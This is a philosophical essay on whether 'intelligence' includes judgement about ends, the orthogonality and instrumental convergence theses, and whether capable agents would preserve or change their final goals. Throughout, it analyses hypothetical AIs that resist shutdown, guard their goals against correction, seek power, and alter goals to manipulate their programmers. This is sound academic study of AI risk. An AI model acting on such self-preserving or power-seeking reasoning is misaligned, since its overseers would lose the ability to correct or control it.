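A technical sense of "intelligence" is useful only if readers can keep it in mind. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), the psychologists Myers and Everett reported nine studies, with nearly 4,000 participants in total, of whether people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. In one, 695 British adults read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, and were told that experts had rated it or him extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the highly intelligent agents as more moral than those with very low intelligence. The difference in described intelligence accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in these ratings, after setting aside other factors in the design.

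In another study, 739 people rated an agent with very low intelligence or morality, then read that a breakthrough had greatly increased that trait. Increasing intelligence raised morality ratings more for OmegaAI than for Tom.

These participants might have meant only that a clever machine knows more about moral rules. Myers and Everett therefore separated moral competence from moral motivation in three more studies, with 353, 362 and 365 people. Competence covered knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes and explaining why an act was wrong, while motivation covered caring about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. Myers and Everett also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent was pursuing, which is close to Bostrom's stipulated definition.

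Participants still expected more intelligent agents to be better motivated. When they read about a sudden increase in intelligence, their ratings of moral motivation rose by a standardised effect of 1.07 for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. In the last study, Myers and Everett asked directly how the breakthrough would change the agent. People expected moral motivation to increase by similar amounts for the AI and the man (0.92 and 0.89), and moral competence to increase more (1.25 for both). They also expected the AI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

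These results do not establish that good ends are part of what people mean by "intelligence". People also expect tall men to be heavy, without thinking that "tall" means "heavy". The participants may have been thinking of real AI products. As Myers and Everett note, more capable models tend to match human moral judgements better, largely because companies train them to. Another possible explanation is a general tendency to expect good qualities to go together, because participants also rated agents as more intelligent after the agents became more moral.

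The experiments show that people can read a purely instrumental definition and still draw conclusions about motives that it does not support. Myers and Everett kept the word "intelligence" in their questions, so they did not test whether replacing it with Armstrong's "efficiency" would have weakened the inference.

### Whether general intelligence requires goals of one's own

In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, already have general intelligence. They used an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they looked for abilities in many areas, including practical reasoning, and strong performance in each.

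They granted that the models do not form independent goals or act unprompted as humans do. "But intelligence does not require autonomy," they wrote, in a passage that a reader quoted in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. They compared the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.

The reader, Will Conner, thought this was much too quick. He found it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively, and thought the commentary gave hardly any argument against this. Another reader, Daniel Story, complained that the commentary's use of "intelligence" shifts. It defines general intelligence by comparison with humans, but then treats requiring a body as bias in favour of humans, even though some human cognitive tasks involve movement.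 The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence".

An agent could meet Conner's requirement by forming new instrumental goals, without assessing any final goal. If the roof leaks, for example, the librarian forms the new goal of moving the books, but that goal serves an end she already had.

The commentary's denial that intelligence requires autonomy also leaves open whether intelligence includes reasoning about ends. An oracle could give an excellent answer when asked whether loans are a good measure of a library, without starting anything itself. A program that chose a new final goal at random every morning would form its own goals without showing any judgement. The commentary's definition seems to include reasoning about ends, because working out what a library is for is a cognitive task that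 humans do. However, the word "almost" would allow a system to lack that ability. A definition based on what humans can do is therefore broader than one based on achieving given goals.

### Three tests of a definition

Some definitions are better than others, even if nobody can prove a definition true. A good one may fit how people ordinarily use the word, help explain something, or serve the purpose people want it for.

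Instrumental definitions fit ordinary use fairly well. People call a skilful fraudster intelligent, and Armstrong notes that famous scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton. Newton's grudges do not make anyone think him less clever. But a fraudster usually wants something ordinary, such as money. Many people would hesitate to call a man highly intelligent if he spent forty years devising ingenious ways to stamp the same library book, and their hesitation counts somewhat against the definitions. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) draws a similar contrast between skill with means and the way people think of intelligent humans.

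Instrumental definitions can also depart from ordinary use by counting success achieved without intelligence. Guan's *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?* describes students who solve a mathematics problem by blindly following a procedure, and a man who grows rich because house prices rise in his neighbourhood. McCarthy's definition can exclude the homeowner because it counts only the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the students would have little intelligence because they would fail in most unfamiliar environments. So the better instrumental definitions can handle these cases.

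Instrumental definitions are weaker as explanations. If intelligence is just the ability to achieve goals, saying that the librarian achieved hers because she was intelligent explains little. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recall a similar complaint about psychology, which Edwin Boring summed up in 1923 by saying that intelligence is what the tests test. An instrumental definition explains more if success at some tasks predicts success at new and different ones, because there is then a general ability that researchers can study.

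Whether that ability extends to ends is partly an empirical question. The librarian used foresight both to plan her opening hours and to see that her first idea of a good library was mistaken. If people generally use the same abilities for both, a definition that covers only the planning will hide a real connection. Stanovich found that scores on intelligence tests often predict rational thinking only modestly. This might suggest that the abilities are separate, but it doesn't settle the question, because most of his tasks tested people's beliefs and choices, not whether their goals were worth having.

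Instrumental definitions suit some purposes better than others. They work well for a researcher comparing two programs, because they keep the goal fixed while she scores them. They also suit a forecaster who knows that a system will keep its goal. They are less suitable for a company deciding what kind of machine to build, because a machine earns no credit under them for noticing that an instruction was foolish. If most people respond as Myers and Everett's participants did, the definitions are least suitable for telling the public how far to trust a machine.

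### When the stipulation is harmless

One can check an argument that uses a word in a stipulated sense by replacing the word with its definition. Suppose a consultant tells the council that a program is highly intelligent, meaning that it is very good at achieving the goals people set it. If he concludes that it will probably increase the library's loans, his argument still works after the replacement. But if he concludes that it will run the library sensibly, his argument fails, because a program can be good at achieving set goals without having good sense about what a library should be. The second conclusion relies on the ordinary meaning of "intelligent", which leads people to expect good sense as well.

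Leaving judgement about ends out of the definition of intelligence does not show that the two vary independently. Weight is not part of the definition of height, yet taller people tend to be heavier. It would therefore be the opposite mistake to infer from the definition that a more intelligent machine will be no better at judging ends. Bostrom's claim that a machine could have one without the other is weaker than the claim that the two are usually unrelated, and he supported it with further arguments. A definition alone could not establish either claim, so some critics of the argument that AI is dangerous look for places where its conclusions require more than the stipulated sense of intelligence provides.

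## Whether arguments about dangerous AI use two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon argue that the usual argument for fearing AI fails because it uses two senses of "intelligence". The argument starts from the claim that a system far more intelligent than people would escape their control. It then uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to show that the system's goals might be terrible. Whether the objection is fair depends on the exact content of the thesis and how much of it the argument requires.

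### What the orthogonality thesis says

Bostrom pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. He called these "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so nearly every point represents an agent that could exist. He explained in a footnote that he meant only that most combinations are logically possible. Giving a highly intelligent system some particular goal might still be very hard.

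He allowed a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish a stronger version of the orthogonality thesis, that almost any intelligence and goal can go together in every environment, from a weaker one, that they can do so in some environment. Suppose a town council inspects its programs and deletes any that care only about loans. A clever program with that goal would have a reason to change it, so its intelligence and that goal might not stay together in that town, though they could elsewhere.

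Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes a strong form of the thesis, which holds that there is no difficulty in an intelligent agent having a given goal beyond the difficulty of computing that goal. In his example, an alien offers people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make, and they would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. The example shows that ordinary planning skill works for silly goals, but because these people want the money, it doesn't show that anyone could want paperclips for their own sake.

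To argue that agents with strange goals would be dangerous, Bostrom added the instrumental convergence thesis to the orthogonality thesis. It holds that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. A system whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi could always use more computers, and it might get them at people's expense.

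### Armstrong's argument that such agents could exist

Armstrong thinks the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted above all to be less efficient would not stay efficient, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, and argues that highly intelligent agents could have any other goal. He sees no need to argue separately about less intelligent agents, because one can always make an agent less intelligent.

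His argument begins with AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest score on Legg and Hutter's measure. AIXI accepts any reward function. Anyone who can measure progress toward a goal can use that measurement as a reward, and AIXI will collect it about as well as any agent could. It would pursue loans or the stamping of a single book with equal skill.

Nobody can build AIXI, so Armstrong imagined an agent with similar powers and some goal G. Its task is to design a second agent that could run in the real world and would be as good as possible at achieving G there. If it succeeds, an efficient agent with goal G can exist in our world, even though its designer can't.

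Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore say that, for some goal G, there can be no efficient real-world algorithm for pursuing G. Armstrong argued that a human society with enormous resources and knowledge of AI would then fail to design such an algorithm even if it spent a million years trying, and that neither training by reward nor evolution could produce one. He found these claims extraordinarily strong.

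He also described how to build such agents from parts. One part of a program could threaten to erase the rest unless it worked towards G. The threatened part might care only about surviving, but it would use all its intelligence to pursue G, so the whole program would behave as an intelligent agent with that goal. For superhuman systems he used an Oracle, an AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of different actions. A program of ordinary ability that wanted only loans could ask the Oracle which plan would produce the most loans, then carry it out. Together they would be a superintelligent agent devoted to loans. Anyone who denied that this was possible would have to say that nobody could build an Oracle, yet any superintelligent agent must be able to predict what its actions will do.

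The AIXI step shows slightly less than it seems to, because an agent that can maximise any reward is not quite the same as an agent that can have any goal. AIXI pursues the reward it receives, so if it could tamper with the loan counter, it would no longer need anyone to borrow books. The argument also requires goals that someone can measure. "As many loans as possible" is easy to measure but "a good library" is not, so the argument works better for crude goals than for sensible ones.

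Someone might also doubt that the imaginary designer would succeed, because any agent clever enough to pursue G in the real world might start to think about G and lose interest in it. The Oracle weakens this doubt because its intelligence and its goal are in separate parts of the system. On the whole, Armstrong makes a convincing case that highly capable agents with very strange goals are possible.

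### Whether such agents are likely

According to the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, but Armstrong pointed out that this does not make all goals equally likely. Any real AI system will come from a particular team using particular methods, and the team will probably aim at a narrow range of goals. Armstrong thought the thesis mattered to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

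Some recent critics think the paperclip scenario is misleading even as a warning. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls it highly unrealistic because it separates intelligence completely from values. In evolved creatures the two developed together, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Bostrom had already accepted much of this. He expected an evolved alien to care about things like food, injury and its offspring, but pointed out that an artificial mind need not come from evolution. The evidence about organisms therefore does not show that strange goals are impossible, though it may still bear on how likely they are in systems that learn from human writing, which is full of human values.

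According to Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Peter Railton thinks that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to moral considerations may have a common root. If so, removing a system's ability to respond to moral considerations might seriously damage its ability to respond to evidence. Dung notes that this is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because it would make a superintelligence with bad goals unlikely rather than impossible.

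He cites reinforcement learning as evidence against it, because people can train systems to excel at more or less any reward function, including foolish ones. Some game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles forever because this collects points. But he admits that nobody knows whether such a wide variety of rewards could also produce the ability to solve complex problems in the real world. If only some rewards could, high ability would place some limits on goals.

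*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) doubts that a superintelligent system would understand morality or instructions so poorly that people would have to give it crude goals. In one well-known kind of failure, a simple system collects keys and ignores the chests they open. The paper points out that any current language model could explain why this is a mistake. This is reassuring if a model's understanding helps people give it the goal they intended, as it plausibly does, but less so if a model can understand what people wanted and still pursue something else.

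Defenders of the orthogonality thesis also disagree about how much to infer from it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes it to mean that skill in means-end reasoning does not guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare. The paper concludes only that if most possible goals would lead an agent to seek power, people should not release a system feeling extremely confident that it won't. Bostrom went further, saying that a superintelligence that valued only the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. That may be true, but the orthogonality thesis does not establish this engineering claim, and companies do not simply build whatever is easiest.

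### Müller and Cannon's argument

Armstrong noticed that opposition to the thesis sounds better in some words than in others. It seems plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" designed by humans would accomplish the same task. He took this to show that words like "rational" bring in misleading associations. One could equally suspect that "efficient" leaves out something that a really capable system would have. Müller and Cannon develop a suspicion of this kind. They set out the standard argument roughly as follows:

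1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could end the human species.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes meaning between them. The first premise relies on Bostrom's description of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This is the general intelligence people have, but more of it. The second relies on his stipulation that intelligence is skill in instrumental reasoning. If so, the argument makes the same mistake as the textbook fallacy that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark.

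Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one sense throughout. They think the second premise becomes doubtful if both are about general intelligence, because people can reflect on their goals and give them up. Someone raised to count grains of sand could come to see that this was pointless, and a far better intellect should be able to do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first premise is doubtful. Some programs already play chess and Go far better than any person without endangering anyone. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to discover that it could win more games by getting more computing power or interfering with its opponents. Müller and Cannon describe this as moving to a wider frame, where a frame is roughly the set of things an agent treats as relevant to its problem.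 They consider the ability to change frames an important part of general intelligence.

They illustrate this with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem stays much the same throughout the fighting. The general has to keep working out what her problem is, because different things become relevant as the battle changes. She may decide to lose the battle to win the war. They think calling both "problem solvers" hides the difference between optimising within one frame and working out which of many frames to use.

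Their last illustration is an imaginary Go program with superhuman instrumental intelligence. People who fear such a program suppose that it could have thoughts like these:

- It could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent.
- It cannot win if someone turns it off.
- It should kill all humans, because that would improve its chances of winning.

But they seem to suppose that other thoughts would not be available to it:

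- Winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery.
- Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal.
- Some things are more important than winning at Go.

Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can work out so much about the world would stop short of reflecting on its goals. They find this limit arbitrary and conclude that no single notion of intelligence is broad enough to account for the danger and narrow enough to exclude reflection on goals. However, they accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, and they say that their argument may be mistaken.

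### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. His paper *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) starts from four ways an intelligent agent might fail to replace a bad goal with a better one. Müller and Cannon had listed all four and found them implausible, because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

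- **The agent cannot reflect on its goals.** He rejects this, because a superintelligent agent can by definition do any kind of thinking that people can do.
- **It can reflect on them but does not.** He thinks this is an open question. The agent would constantly think about its instrumental goals. Whether it also stood back from its final goal might depend on its design.
- **It reflects but never revises its final goal.** He thinks this is nearly always right, because the agent would judge any new goal by the goal it already had.
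- **It revises its goal but does not act on the new one.** He rejects this as a contradiction, because in AI a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

Häggström's case depends mainly on the third possibility. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a brilliant paperclip maker could not see that something else was worthier and pursue that instead. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal had never been simply to make paperclips. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that such a stable final goal is possible, which is part of what he was defending.

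He answers the question about the Go program by separating two senses in which a thought can be accessible. A thought is weakly accessible to an agent that can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the agent can also conclude that it is true. All the thoughts about honour and promises are weakly accessible to a superintelligent program, because it can consider anything that people can. But more intelligence can make a thought less accessible in the strong sense. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false.

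Häggström thinks the moral thoughts may be like this. To an agent that cares only about winning at Go, he says, "better" means "better for winning at Go". In that sense, it is false that keeping a promise is better, other things being equal, because the agent wins just as many games either way. On this account, the agent rejects the thought because it is intelligent, not because its intelligence is limited.

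This reply seems too quick. When people say that keeping promises is better, they do not mean that it helps anyone win at Go, so a program that read the sentence that way would have misunderstood it. Häggström also considers readings that don't depend on the program's goal, such as taking "killing all humans is bad" to mean that it would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. The program could conclude that this was true and carry on as before, because its goal does not involve pleasure or suffering. This reply is better, and it allows the moral thoughts to be true. It leaves open whether a program could recognise that an act was wrong, in the full sense of the word, and still have no motivation to avoid it.

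### Wider means and questioned ends

A system can consider more facts and actions without changing the standard by which it judges them. Suppose the library program at first controls only the shelves and the loan period. Later it learns that the school library is lending to children who might otherwise borrow from the program's own library, that it could persuade the council to count renewals as loans, and that it will produce no loans if someone switches it off. Its frame is now much wider, but each discovery matters only because it affects the number of loans, and nothing has required the program to consider whether loans are worth having.

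The same is true of the general. Müller and Cannon say that she decides which goals matter, but the goal she gives up is winning one battle, which she wanted only in order to win the war. She would be questioning her final goal if she asked whether the war was worth winning, but she could be a superb general without ever asking that.

Their example of an adult playing chess with a young child comes closer. The adult may let the child win because she thinks the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. She can set aside the goal of winning because she already cares about the child. A program whose only goal was winning could fully understand why she did this without that giving it a reason to do the same.

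The line between the two groups of thoughts is not arbitrary. The program can have all of them, but the thought about being turned off affects its plans because being turned off would affect its chances of winning. The thought that some things matter more than Go would change its plans only if the program could be motivated by something other than winning.

However, a wider frame sometimes forces an agent to think about its end, because a goal that is clear in a narrow task can become vague in a wider one. While the library program controls only shelves, everyone knows what counts as a loan. Once it can write software and open accounts, it is unclear whether lending to an invented reader counts, or lending a book for one second. If its goal is defined as the number on a counter, anything the counter records as a loan counts. If its designers gave it the goal in ordinary words, the program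 has to decide what counts, and so has to specify the goal in Richardson's sense. This supports Müller and Cannon to some extent, since a broadly capable system with a goal of that kind could not avoid all reasoning about ends, though it might still decide that invented readers count.

### What the danger requires

Go programs are harmless because they are good at only one thing. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence already requires success in a wide range of environments, and a system that could achieve goals in enough environments could plan, persuade people and write software. Such a system would be far more dangerous than a Go program even if it reasoned only about means. Dung thinks it plausible that an AI could overpower humanity if it were better than people in only a few strategically important areas.

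The standard argument therefore doesn't need Bostrom's broad description of superintelligence. Its first premise could be that AI systems may become much better than people at achieving goals in a wide range of environments, and that people may then be unable to control them. Its second could be that a system with that ability might have more or less any final goal. Both premises would then use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense.

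A system like this could almost certainly reason about ethics. Müller and Cannon take the orthogonality thesis to deny any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. But as Dung replies, the thesis is about which final goals an agent has, not how well it can reason about morality. Under the thesis, a superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only to make paperclips.

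Müller and Cannon's charge still applies to anyone who concludes that a capable system will never question its goal just because "intelligence" is defined as skill with means. Bostrom and Häggström avoid this mistake because they give a separate reason to expect an agent to keep its goal, which is that changing it would usually make the present goal harder to achieve.

The case for danger therefore also needs the premise that a system able to question its final goal might well keep it. The orthogonality thesis does not establish this, because an agent could have almost any goal today and give it up tomorrow. Armstrong said he was arguing about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, and was not trying to show that the two could vary freely over time.

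## Whether an agent that can question its goals would change them

A highly intelligent agent with a foolish goal today could have a better one next year. In his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives", the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the usual reason to doubt that its goal would change. He imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist alters its utility function so that it enjoys burning them. The altered agent would destroy what it used to value, so an agent that foresees such a change has a strong reason to prevent it. Omohundro expected capable systems to go to great lengths to protect their utility functions.

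Bostrom argued similarly that an agent has a reason now to keep its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He called the instrumental goal of keeping them "goal-content integrity". The argument does not cover instrumental goals, which a sensible agent changes whenever it learns something relevant.

### The paperclip maker's calculation

Suppose a machine wants only to make paperclips, and something prompts it to consider caring about wetlands instead. It expects to make 100 clips if it keeps its goal. If it switches, it expects to make only 5 but save 40 wetlands that would otherwise dry up. Because it has not switched yet, it compares the two futures by the number of clips, and so prefers to keep its goal. The wetlands count for nothing in this comparison, and neither does the fact that the machine would be glad afterwards if it switched.

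The machine can reason this way without being stubborn, even if it knows that someone who loved wetlands would tell it to switch. Bostrom thought that a piece of software could have even more reason to keep its goals than to survive. If the paperclip maker could hand its factory to an exact copy, it would lose nothing by shutting down, but a successor with other goals might make no clips.

This calculation explains Häggström's answer to Lindenfors, which is that if a machine switched from making paperclips to a worthier goal, making paperclips was never its whole goal. On his account, its goal was to make paperclips until it found a goal that was worthier by some deeper measure, and then to pursue that one.

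The circularity he admitted in this answer creates a practical problem. A machine with the short goal and a machine with the long one behave identically until a worthier goal turns up, so years of watching a machine make clips would not reveal which goal it had. If every change of goal shows that the real goal was something else, the claim that agents keep their final goals cannot be false, and it cannot be used to predict what any actual machine will do. The calculation with 100 and 5 clips is more useful because it describes how a particular kind of machine decides. If a machine scores every option, including changing itself, by how many clips will result, it will normally keep its goal.

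### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Bostrom's claims about what capable agents will seek rely only on the first. Southan and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

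1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
2. Until an agent drops a goal, it can do everything that the goal requires of it at the time.
3. Once it has dropped the goal, means-rationality no longer requires it to do anything for that goal.
4. So at no moment does the agent fail to take the means to a goal it has at that moment.
5. So an agent that drops its goal is not means-irrational.

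In an example adapted from theirs, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a certain button on the first day. She paints all day without pressing it, and wakes up with no interest in the wall. She worked towards the goal for as long as she had it. A defender of goal preservation has to find a mistake in how Marian handled the means, because replying that a blue wall was worth having would be a judgement about ends.

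The obvious objection concerns the first day, when Marian wanted a blue wall and knew that she would not get one unless she pressed the button. By not pressing it, she failed to take a necessary means to her goal. Southan and colleagues reply that an agent should not normally arrange to lack the means it will need later, except when the means it will lack is the goal itself, because the agent then fails only to get something it no longer wants.

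The exception is hard to justify. Suppose Marian had instead lent her only brush to a neighbour for the second day. She would have made her mistake on the first day, when she lent it. Losing the goal leaves the wall half painted, as losing the brush would, and on the first day she wanted the wall to be blue, not merely to avoid failing at whatever she wanted at the time. An agent with only that second aim could succeed completely by wanting nothing else.

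One could also reject the move from step 4 to step 5. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone may be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. For example, a librarian who intends to catalogue the local histories by December can skip any one evening and still finish. If she skips them all, she has been irrational over the year, though perhaps not on any particular evening. This shows that checking each moment separately is not enough to tell whether someone was rational. It gives less support to the claim that Marian was irrational, because the librarian had her goal all year and Marian lost hers halfway through.

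The timing argument works better when there is no button. Under the version of the means-end requirement that Wallace adopted, a person must not intend an end while declining a means she believes necessary, but she can comply by dropping the end. Marian violates this on the first day, because she still intends to have a blue wall but declines to keep the goal it depends on. Someone who simply changes her mind need not violate it, because there may be no time when she has the goal and is arranging to lose it. So Southan and colleagues seem to be right that an agent can give up a final goal without failing at means-end reasoning, but wrong about agents that knowingly let themselves lose one later.

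### What rationality permits and what a machine will do

Even if an agent can rationally drop its goal, it may be very unlikely to do so. Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and they do not predict that AI systems will change theirs. A machine that always takes the option with the highest expected number of paperclips will keep its goal whether or not switching would be irrational, just as a chess program protects its queen though it has no obligation to.

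Whether a machine would change its goals depends on how it evaluates the future. Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and two colleagues analyzed this mathematically in a 2016 paper on agents that can rewrite themselves. They concluded that this ability is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of using it and judges them by its present utility function.

The paperclip maker meets both conditions. A machine that planned only for today would not foresee the effects of changing its goal. It would have no preference between two actions that would each produce ten clips today, even if one would also change its goal to making cakes. A machine that judged the future by whatever goal it would have by then could do best by giving itself the easiest goal available, such as having at least one paperclip exist.

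Goal preservation is therefore a feature of agents that judge the future by what they care about now. Many people do this about some things. A father would refuse a pill that made him indifferent to his children, even if he would be contented afterwards. An intelligent machine need not judge the future this way. But a machine that did not judge its later actions by its present aim would be bad at any project that took months, so people who want such projects done have a reason to build machines that preserve their goals.

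### Cases in which changing a goal serves it

An agent that judges by its present goal will sometimes decide to change that goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI, which cares about ecosystems and can read the paperclip maker's code, orders it to care about ecosystems too. The more powerful AI will smash the paperclip maker and destroy every clip it finds if the machine refuses, but will create and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> clips if it obeys. Obeying leads to far more clips, so the paperclip maker rewrites its goal. Häggström adds that an agent following functional decision theory, a recent and disputed theory meant partly to protect agents from blackmail, would apparently refuse.

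In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström give three conditions that account for most cases in which an agent would change its goal. The agent expects the change to serve its old goal, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its goal.

Promises are a simple example. Suppose the paperclip maker's programmers fear it and plan to switch it off after it has made 20 clips. It could promise to look after their interests, but they know it would have no reason to keep its word once they could no longer switch it off. If it visibly rewrites its goal to give equal weight to clips and to the programmers' wishes, they will let it run and it will make 60 clips, which is better even by its old goal. Threats can work the same way. Omohundro suggested that an agent might add a desire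 for revenge to its utility function, even when revenge would set back its other goals, and show this to its opponents to deter them from attacking.

Miller and colleagues also describe a paperclip maker that expects to meet enemies. It makes itself hate green paperclips and lets everyone know. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which increases the total number of paperclips, as it originally wanted.

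A series of such changes can end badly by the standard of the first goal. Suppose a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance, and each shows good faith by adopting a goal that weights clips and tacks equally. A third agent, which loves tacks and detests clips, then threatens war unless the other two adopt its goal. Under their shared goal, the extra tacks from cooperating outweigh the loss of every clip, so they agree. The former paperclip maker has consented to both changes and now wants there to be no paperclips. It could have protected itself at the first change by also acquiring a strong aversion to any later change that was bad for clips, but its ally would then have trusted it less.

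Miller and colleagues think that original goals would almost disappear if many agents with the same technology competed for scarce resources and could not agree to limit the competition. Other things being equal, an agent would prefer an ally whose utility function gave loyalty 51 per cent of its weight over one whose function gave it 50 per cent. Each agent would have to give up a little more of its original goal to stay competitive, and the survivors would end up with nearly the same goal.

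These cases show that highly intelligent agents might change their final goals, but the paperclip maker never finds anything wrong with making paperclips. It would accept Häggström's ultimatum even if ecosystems were worthless, and without a threat or a bribe it would keep its goal however valuable ecosystems were. Bostrom adds that an agent may delete part of its goal because storing it uses more resources than it is worth, again without judging the goal's merits. He mentions one case closer to reasoning about ends. An agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that acts from compassion, and could revise its other goals to fit.

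### Revising utilities as people revise beliefs

In all these cases, the agent changes its goal because of the effects the change will have. People do not usually change their beliefs for that reason. A librarian who finds the door locked stops believing that the library is open, without first considering the effects of changing that belief. As Vassend noted, formal decision theory leaves an agent free to revise its utilities too. The theory prescribes choices based on the agent's current utilities and does not require those utilities to stay the same.

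A paperclip maker might come to value wetlands by spending time in one, without comparing how many clips each choice would produce. But if it foresaw this change, its current goals would give it a reason to prevent it. If it expected an afternoon in a marsh to leave it with 95 fewer clips, it would stay in the factory. Its goals would change only if it couldn't avoid the experience or didn't foresee its effect. People are often in that position, because they can rarely predict which experiences will change what they care about.

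Some philosophers have tried to work out how often an agent would want to keep its desires if we knew nothing about them. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires, with no bias towards any outcome. Sia will later choose between two prizes, A and B, but first she must decide whether to change her desires. If she changes them, she will certainly choose B. If she cares only about which prize she gets, then half the time she will prefer A and keep her desires. Otherwise she will prefer B and not mind whether they change.

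The agent may also care about the change itself, so that getting B with new desires is a different outcome from getting B with her old ones. If she keeps her old desires, she can choose between A and B. If she changes them, she can get only B with new desires. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50 per cent likely to keep her old desires. If the values of these three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that she keeps her old desires is two-thirds.

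Sia tends to keep her desires because doing so leaves her more options, and Gallow expects this to hold in many other decisions. He retains the conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence*, the scholarly version of the paper. But he also describes a decision in which it fails. Sia wants only to press the left-hand of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want to press the right-hand one instead, and pressing the right-hand one makes her want to press the left again. She could therefore preserve her goal only by never pressing the left-hand button.

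A two-in-three chance falls well short of Häggström's claim that final goals would rarely or never change outside special situations. The difference arises partly because Sia may like or dislike having her desires changed, whereas the paperclip maker cares only about clips. Designers also don't pick a system's desires at random, so we can infer little from Gallow's result about what any particular system will do. He thinks researchers need empirical work to find out what desires, if any, future AI systems are likely to have.

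### Goals that are many, vague or in conflict

The paperclip maker also has an unusually clear goal. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, an online discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, a reader compared people reflecting on their goals to someone lost in an unfamiliar region, wondering whether to walk towards a mountain. The reader thought an AI with a programmed utility function would be like someone with a map and satellite navigation, who has no need to wonder. Häggström similarly suspects that people search for the meaning of life because they cannot see their final goals clearly, or whether they have any.

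An agent with several goals may have no rule for trading one off against another. Suppose a library program has two final goals, loans and hours of quiet study, and nobody has told it how many loans an hour is worth. One plan would bring 100 loans and 10 hours, and another would bring 60 loans and 40 hours. If an hour counts as one loan, the first plan scores higher, 110 to 100. If an hour counts as two loans, the second scores higher, 140 to 120.

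The program could copy the paperclip maker and ask which weighting it would do best to adopt, but each weighting favours its own adoption. If an hour is worth one loan, the program does better to adopt that weighting and carry out the first plan, whereas if an hour is worth two, it does better to adopt that one and carry out the second. The argument for goal preservation cannot settle the choice, because the program does not yet have a settled standard to preserve.

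In "Superintelligence as Superethical" (2017), the philosopher Steve Petersen accepted that goals favourable to human beings are probably too abstract to program in advance. He argued that if a superintelligent system had to learn complex final goals instead, it would in effect be reasoning about them. He thought this meant making the goals cohere, much as Richardson's librarian tests each idea of a good library against her other ends. He then argued that a superintelligence would see especially clearly that no sharp lines separate one agent's goals from another's. Its reasoning might therefore take other agents' goals into account and so be ethical.

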